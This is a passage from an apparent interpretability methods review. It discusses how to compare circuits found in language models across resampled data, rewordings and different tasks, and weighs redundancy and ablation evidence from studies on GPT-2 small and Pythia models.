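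Units near the cut-off add more variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a remedy for image classifiers. The method repeats the search on 1,000 randomly thinned versions of a dataset, keeps the units that appear often enough, and leaves borderline ones undecided. Over 40 repetitions for each of 100 image classes, the circuits overlapped by 0.97 on average. This suggests that the procedure itself adds little noise, but the repetitions all started from the same images, so they did not test whether new images would give the same circuit.

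### The three overlaps a selector claim needs

To separate a change of task from a change of wording and from noise, researchers need three comparisons:

- **Resamples:** both sets of prompts say "state the antonym".
- **Wordings:** one set says "state the antonym" and the other says "give the opposite".
- **Tasks:** one set says "state the antonym" and the other says "state the comparative".

Each comparison should use two separate samples of adjectives, with the same method, unit, circuit size and number of prompts. The overlaps in this table are invented:

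| Resamples | Wordings | Tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.45 | The task changes the circuit and the wording hardly does |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 | The wording could account for most of the difference between tasks |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Both tasks use nearly the same circuit |
| 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | The measurement is too noisy to reveal a difference |

As with the judging prompts, the first pattern would support a selector, and the second would count against a selector that works regardless of how the prompt states the task. The third would count against selection at the chosen scale, though not at a finer one. The fourth would be inconclusive. An overlap of 0.45 between tasks appears in three of the four rows, so that figure can't be interpreted without the other two.

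A single pair of wordings could be unusual, so the comparison needs many pairs. The 200 rephrasings that Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected for each instruction would be enough. The different wordings must also require the same computation. The two groups of templates used with GPT-2 small may not have met this condition.

The published overlaps can't be combined to fill in the table. Méloux and colleagues compared resamples and wordings, but not different tasks on the same query. Li and Subramani compared tasks, but with only one format per task. They also measured the overlap in components, while Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap in connections.

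Bayat Makou and colleagues made a similar comparison, but varied token frequency instead of wording. They had Pythia models continue sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the next token is D. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture, and extracted each circuit three times with fresh data.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped by only 0.385, slightly more than the 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore not by itself evidence of separate mechanisms. Across the five models, the difference between these two overlaps was 0.013 to 0.032. It was statistically reliable, so frequency did affect which connections the search chose, but noise accounted for most of the variation.

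### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two faithful circuits can differ because the model has more parts than a circuit needs. Suppose four connections each add 1 to the logit difference between "short" and "taller", and a total of 2 is enough to reproduce the behaviour. One search could return the first two connections and another the last two. The circuits would not overlap, although the model uses all four connections on every prompt.

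Chen and colleagues searched for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They trained a set of switches to find a small set of connections that could identify the indirect object with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections again. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit, yet both chose the right name every time. They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at once, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

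Their ablations make it doubtful that these two mechanisms are independent. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. The few shared connections may therefore be disproportionately important. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared every time, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy.

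A circuit that works in isolation may also do something the intact model doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that three connections alone give 86.7% accuracy. These connections run from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head, and from there to the output. They determine what the head copies but not where it attends. In the 2022 circuit, this head suppresses the names it attends to. The three connections probably work by suppressing the repeated name more because it appears twice, which is much simpler than the 2022 circuit's three-step procedure. When Chen and colleagues searched each name order separately, they also found accurate circuits that used none of the three connections.

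The number of alternative circuits depends partly on what the circuit has to reproduce, and a stricter target evidently rules out some of them. Chen and colleagues ran Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning method with two goals. The lowest overlap between runs was 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their different circuits did the same thing. In Pythia-1.4b, they started with the connections that all the bands shared and added those found for only one. The added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, so connections that seemed specific to one band were useful for all of them. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another.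 In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time.

Their tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. In the artificial task where one cue calls for copying and the other for a memorised answer, direct ablations showed that six small models relied on different components under the two cues. Their tests also found differences in the structure and function of the circuits.

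Redundancy weakens the objection from rewording, because a search could find different parts of one mechanism for two wordings of the same instruction. It weakens the evidence for selectors just as much, because a search could also find different parts of one mechanism for "antonym" and "comparative". If redundancy made the search results random, it would also lower the overlap between resamples, so a larger difference between tasks than between resamples would need another explanation. The frequency bands show that this explanation can be trivial, since a small change in the scores can consistently favour one of several interchangeable connections.

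Researchers therefore also need to run each circuit on the other task's prompts, keeping only that circuit's own connections. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. A test this lenient could make circuits seem interchangeable because of connections that neither contains.
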